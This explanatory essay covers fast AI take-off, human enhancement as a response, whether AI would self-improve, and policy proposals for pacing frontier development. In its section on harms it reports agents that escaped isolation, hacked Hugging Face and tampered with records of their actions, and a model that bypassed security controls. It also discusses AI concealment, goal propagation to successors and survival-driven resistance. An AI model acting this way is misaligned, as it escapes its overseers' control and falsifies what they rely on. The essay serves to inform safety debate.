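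Hanson's view of leaks has held up well for AI so far, since rival developers have adopted one another's best ideas. But a leak helps a rival only if it arrives in time. A six-month lead is half a round if a round takes a year, and about 180 rounds if it takes a day. Shorter rounds therefore strengthen Shulman's argument, unless the leader soon runs out of improvements or has to wait for new chips.

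Shulman's argument about loyalty is probably stronger for a government project, and Hanson's for a commercial one. A government that feared its rivals would have a strong reason to pay for all that testing, while a company in a hurry to sell might not. Hanson later suggested in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman was picturing a mind's values as something like a small file that is easy to store and copy. Nobody has found such a file in a brain. Copying the whole brain would copy its values too, but keeping them the same while the copies learned and changed would be much harder.

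Either way, starting from human minds would not prevent a dangerous concentration of power. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, the paper in which Shulman proposed time-limited copies, concludes that tightly united groups of emulations could override human values, but could also help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

Emulation may also arrive too late to help people keep up with AI. Shulman warned in 2023 that studying the brain closely enough to emulate it might first teach researchers how to build a brain-like AI.

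### Enhancing people to make AI safer

Some people who fear a fast take-off want to enhance humans because they hope enhanced people could work out how to build AI safely. They don't expect enhanced people to win a race against AI.

The difficulty they have in mind is the alignment problem, or how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think it can be solved, but not by today's researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, also on their book's website, they compare these researchers to alchemists, who believed they were close to turning lead into gold and couldn't tell they were wrong. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a mistake about superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would be much better at noticing when their own ideas didn't work.

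They give several reasons to trust enhanced people more than AI:

- Enhanced people would start with human values. They would have the same basic brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and other people could understand them fairly well.
- The upgrades could be small. Researchers would need to be clever enough to solve the problem, not millions of times as clever as anyone alive.
- Progress could be slow. The people in charge could choose candidates who were visibly kind, and watch how each small upgrade affected them before trying a larger one.

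Each round of human enhancement would take too long to keep up with AI, but the delay would also give people time to notice mistakes. If one group of enhanced children turned out to be ill or cruel, doctors would have years to find out before anyone repeated the method. An AI developer might train several new models in that time.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, argues for it more broadly in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), using a version of Bostrom's reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. This is a useful challenge to anyone who opposes enhancement just because it is a change. But it is a weak argument for any particular method, because laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, and a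 sudden change in either direction could disrupt them.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement would weaken the case for building superhuman AI. People want such AI largely because it might cure diseases and make everyone richer, and millions of human geniuses could do much of that instead. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same point and adds that cleverer people might be better at negotiating treaties. This could reduce the pressure on governments to take risks, but would do less to restrain a company that wanted to beat its competitors.

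Yudkowsky and Soares insist that their plan can't work during a race to build AI. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on the problem, and if the enhancement happened before birth, they would first have to grow up. Governments would have to stop AI development before the plan could begin. Enhancement is therefore a way to use a long pause, and it doesn't reduce the danger without a pause.

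### How enhancement could backfire

Benson-Tilsen also wrote one of the most thorough lists of objections, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he warns that he doesn't believe all of them. The most direct objection is that enhanced people might speed up AI development. Developers would offer them high salaries and interesting puzzles, as they already do to clever people. Work on AI capabilities also gives quick feedback and is easy to divide among many people, while alignment research may depend more on a few people thinking patiently about questions that experiments can't yet answer.

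If enhanced researchers sped up AI development and safety research equally, dangerous AI could still arrive before a way to make it safe. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a way to make it safe is 30 years away. Doubling the speed of all the work would shorten those times to 10 and 15 years. In this example, enhancement changes the order only if it speeds up safety research more than one and a half times as much as AI development. Faster AI development would also leave less time for work that smarter people could do only a little faster, such as persuading voters and passing laws.

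Another objection is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. Researchers can measure IQ much more easily than good judgement, so they would probably select for IQ. One reader observed that almost none of the millions of people with very high IQs are trying to reduce the risks from AI. Most of them may have other interests, but people made smarter by enhancement might not work on the problems where they are most needed either.

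Enhancement could also change what people value. The risk is smaller for a child with an unusual combination of ordinary genes, who would still grow up in a human body and a human family. Emulation is the route that could best keep pace with AI, but in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen rates it the method most likely to distort values. The deeper parts of the brain strongly influence what people want, and they are more varied than the cortex and harder to model. Engineers who filled the gaps with whatever seemed to work might produce a mind that talked like the original but cared about different things.

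Finally, access might be unequal. Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement depends on making it widely available, so that the majority who don't want anyone to build dangerous AI become better at stopping the few who do. If only rich families or one country had it, the effect could be the opposite. The first enhanced people might also form a close group that shared the same mistakes, and others might trust them too readily. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, but think good institutions could prevent it. Still, unequal access is hard to avoid when a treatment is new and expensive.

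### Asymmetry or speed?

The asymmetry between people and AI would be less worrying if AI improved slowly. Suppose AI improved by 3% a year and people did not improve at all. AI would need about 23 years to double its ability and more than 230 to increase it a thousandfold. People would eventually fall far behind and might lose control of their future, but several generations would have the chance to prevent it.

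If people could get monthly upgrades that matched AI's, they could keep up with AI, but change would be just as fast. Upgraded officials could make some decisions faster, but elections, trials and long-term safety tests would take as long as before. An error in one upgrade could carry over into the next ten before anyone noticed. People who refused upgrades, or couldn't get them, would fall as far behind their neighbours as everyone falls behind AI in the usual fast take-off scenario.

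So the fear that people won't have time to respond is mostly about speed, and it would remain if the fast minds were human. The gap between AI and people in the ability to upgrade themselves matters more for who ends up in charge. It also helps explain the difference in speed, because people who can't redesign or copy their brains can't shorten their own rounds of improvement.

Human upgrades would reduce the worry most if they were modest, widely shared and in use well before AI could improve itself without help. But the methods closest to working begin with an embryo, so unless AI progress slows a great deal, children born this way will grow up too late to affect the first fast take-off, if there is one.

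## What would make a fast take-off dangerous, and what could slow it?

A fast take-off could do a great deal of good. If AI compressed decades of medical research into a few years, it would save many people who would otherwise die waiting for a cure. But speed makes mistakes harder to notice and correct, and it can upset the balance of power between companies and between countries. Ord describes several ways speed could cause harm, any of which could do damage on its own.

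### From speed to harm

Work that creates risks may speed up more than work that reduces them. GovAI compares viruses with vaccines: AI could help people design both faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one by one. The gap might be smaller in computer security, where attack and defence can both happen as fast as AI can work.

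Governments would find it especially hard to keep up. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI companies could also lose track of their own research. As staff do less of the research themselves, they have fewer chances to spot problems and may eventually lose the expertise to fix them.

Bigger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from small accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents computer-security tests to complete in isolation from one another. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

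Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers got this warning while the agents were still fairly weak. If the next model had been a much bigger jump in capability, the first such incident might have been a catastrophe.

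Slower progress doesn't guarantee a warning, though. In 2021, Yudkowsky discussed take-off speeds with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual take-off. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to behave well, so its operators would be pleased with it until a later version could hide everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were bad at hiding, which is partly why people learned so much from them.

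A flawed model could also pass its flaws on to its successors. It might do this deliberately, by writing training code that gives the next model the same bad goals, and one such model could corrupt every later one. It could also happen by accident. Earlier theoretical work found that a perfect decision-maker would keep its goals however often it modified itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) considers imperfect ones and finds that an AI that sometimes fails to choose the best action can drift exponentially from its intended goals, while one that only lacks some information does not.

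Small errors could add up over many generations of AI. If each generation kept 99% of the intended goals that remained in the one before, about 90% would be left after ten generations and 37% after a hundred. People could correct this drift by inspecting every generation, but not if a new one arrived every few days and each inspection took a month.

Speed can also make a small lead decisive. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more able than its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as able. GovAI warns that a country could use such a gap to turn a modest military lead into an overwhelming one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

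An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would not remove the danger of someone using it to seize power, and might make it worse. Someone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many officials, some of whom may refuse. If the government had automated those officials' work, they would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Older arguments about self-improvement often assumed that an AI would start the process on its own initiative. An AI that chooses actions to reach a goal will behave as if it wants whatever helps it reach that goal, whether or not it has any feelings about it.

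Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that almost any goal would give a sufficiently powerful AI a reason to improve itself. For example, a better learning algorithm would help a robot built only to play chess win more games for the rest of its existence, so few other actions could serve its goal as well as improving that algorithm. Omohundro thought trying to prevent this was hopeless. If engineers locked the robot out of its own code, it would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second machine to run the improved program.

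Omohundro also saw that self-improvement would be risky for the AI. If a change altered its goals even slightly, the AI might spend the rest of its existence working against its current goals. The physicist Max Tegmark makes the same point about people in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), asking who would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. Omohundro concluded that an AI would study itself carefully before making changes, but would still make them.

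Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the risk to an AI of improving itself would often be enough to stop it from doing so. People usually fear a more capable AI because its goals may conflict with theirs, and a less capable AI has the same reason to fear a more capable one.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts taking apart the computers the old one runs on, and the old one can't stop it. Giving the new AI an exact copy of the old one's goal may not help. If the first AI values only the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will value only its own, and the two will compete for steel.

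An AI could try to avoid this by modifying itself instead of building a successor, but its goals might still change along the way. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that an AI whose goals had drifted would not want the old ones back. It probably couldn't predict the change unless it had learned to interpret its own weights, which nobody can yet do well.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might be a threat, and ensuring that the improved version shares its goals.

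- If it recognises the threat but can't yet deal with it, it should leave itself alone.
- If it can improve itself but doesn't recognise the threat, it may go ahead blindly.
- If it can reliably pass on its goals, it can improve itself safely by its own standards, though perhaps not by ours.

He considers the first case the most likely, because people can already see the danger but haven't solved the problem. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly the human level if the AIs could decide. He also thinks AIs would be better than people at agreeing not to race one another.

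Salib's argument is stronger for some upgrades than for others. Retraining an AI or giving it a new architecture could change its goals, but faster chips and a better scaffold don't change its weights. A cautious AI could therefore accept many upgrades that keep its architecture fixed, and these can make it much more capable. The argument is also weaker for an AI that cares how many paper clips exist rather than who makes them. Such an AI would still have to worry that its successor's goals might drift, but a successor that kept the goal would help achieve it.

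An AI's preferences currently have little to do with whether the self-improvement loop runs. Developers decide when to train a new model, and existing models help because developers give them the work. A model that objected might be more dangerous than one that went along. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI that values its own survival and expects a new version to replace it may act against people sooner, even with a plan that might fail.

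### Does the danger depend on self-improvement?

AI could become dangerous through ordinary research, with people designing each model and paying for larger training runs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were not redesigning themselves. Salib expects less self-improvement than most writers on the subject, but he still warns that AI well short of superintelligence could hack computers, deceive people or help terrorists make weapons. He thinks the harm could be on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

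A take-off could be dangerous even if it took longer than days or weeks. In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that four-year doubling would require growth of about 19% a year, much faster than the world economy has ever grown. It now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

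Christiano expects developers to build slightly weaker AI before they build extremely powerful AI, and he thinks the weaker version would be nearly as useful. If so, AI will transform the world before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a slow take-off will bring large effects earlier than a fast one would.

Yudkowsky replied that a design can be 95% complete and still have almost none of the effects of the finished version. Chimpanzees share most of their brain machinery with people, but they can't drive cars, even with ten times as many accidents as human drivers. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky also argued that laws and paperwork would limit the economic effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approving it takes months. He expected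 the economy to keep growing at its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

Events since then have supported Christiano on one point, because AI well short of superintelligence is already very useful. In August 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion a year in revenue (Kahn, 2026). There have also been many warning signs. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had behaved in ways an outside evaluator would consider a problem, though most caused no known harm. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so it's too early to say who was right about the take-off.

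### What researchers have asked governments to do

GovAI's September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions has 22 authors, several of whom work at companies that would have to follow its advice. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Among the others are Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz, who holds a similar post at Microsoft, and Jack Clark, who helped to found Anthropic. The paper asks governments to do three things:

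| Aim | What it would require |
|---|---|
| See how far companies have automated AI research | Companies would report how much of the research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what has gone wrong. Outside evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and some might work inside the companies. |
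| Be able to steer or slow an explosion | Companies would have to meet conditions to continue, such as good monitoring or a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Governments would need ways to pause particular work in data centres and to check that rivals were keeping to an agreement. |
| Prepare for the effects | Governments would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. They would also build up medical defences against engineered diseases and set legal limits on their own use of AI. |

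The reporting rules look like the best place to start, because they impose little burden and would be useful even if no intelligence explosion came. Companies use their best models internally before they release them, and existing laws either don't properly cover that use or don't specify what to report. Spending figures would also help economists estimate whether returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. The rules should also include Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times.

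Giving a government the power to slow research is riskier. GovAI notes that the government could abuse it by holding back every company except a favourite. The paper also recommends that governments prepare in advance, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun.

Many people inside the industry want something similar. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask it to slow the research yet. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a speed limit on self-improvement.

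### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have also promised to take precautions when their models reach certain levels of skill at AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 rules set two such levels. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security.

A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", when it can do AI research entirely by itself, or when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 and this lasts for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's rules at the time also had two levels. The lower was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress.

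A fivefold speed-up is a late point to stop. If the pace of AI progress were doubling every few months, a company could spend "several months" confirming that it had crossed the threshold and be far past it by the time it finished. Whether a threshold counts as crossed also depends on who measures it, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July 2026 models showed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no accident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models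 more capable to projects such as alignment.

OpenAI had already slowed down twice, but only after something went wrong. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security controls to reach the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reported the group's estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but thought it was slightly too low.

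The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff and models can keep developing better algorithms during the delay. A run that starts six weeks late can use what they find in that time, so the finished model should be better than it would have been, making up for much of the delay.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. A delay can allow six weeks of work on security even if it postpones dangerous AI by only three days. So the delay may help make the next model safer, but it gives governments and other companies almost no extra time.

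Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and had already planned to use its chips for later stages of training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that slowdowns needed to be predictable and verifiable across the industry, rather than decided by each company for itself. Evaluators inside Anthropic could answer the commenter's question if the company let them publish their findings.

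### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei's speed limit would bar a developer from using a much more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. This would add a fixed delay to each round of improvement, lengthening the generation time. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment.

Lifland estimates how much such rules would delay two milestones if companies kept to them throughout a take-off. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

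| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The total delay to superintelligence is longer than any single wait because the waits add up over several AI models. The total is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. All these figures come from one model of take-off and are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

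In the earlier example, where each round took at least three months, speed never reached infinity but still rose sixteenfold a year. A waiting period can stop rounds from shrinking to days or hours. To make a take-off slow by government standards, the wait would have to be much longer than 90 days or come with limits on how much research a company does during it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses the 14-day version. He compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. Lifland is more positive, partly because companies would get practice at waiting. But he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible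 and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### The case against restriction

Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the good AI could do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a long pause would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. A waiting period would do much less harm, because doctors and scientists could use a new model during that period, and only research on making AI more capable would have to do without it.

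Competition makes slowing down harder. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company or country that stopped alone could soon lose its lead without making anyone else more careful. But the same reasoning encourages everyone to keep racing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic pushes other companies to go faster by trying to stay in front, even while it tries to set a good example on safety.

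An agreement between countries would avoid this problem if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has suggested the treaties on medium-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, so inspectors would probably have to start with large data centres, which are easier to find.

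Others object to regulation in general. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn replied that many industries do well under safety rules. That is true, but AI rules would have to keep up with a technology that changes much faster than cars do.

The remaining objection is that the evidence for an explosion is weak. Estimates of the returns to AI research fall on both sides of the level needed for acceleration, and GovAI calls its own evidence preliminary. Salib adds that rules aimed at an unlikely danger can waste effort and draw attention away from more likely ones, such as terrorists using existing AI.

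This is a good reason not to ban AI research today, but measuring that research is still worthwhile. Waiting for proof is also risky, since even an ideal observer might recognise an intelligence explosion only a few months before its steepest part. Governments could pass rules now that take effect only if generation times fall sharply or AI's share of the research passes an agreed level. If that never happened, the rules would impose very little burden.
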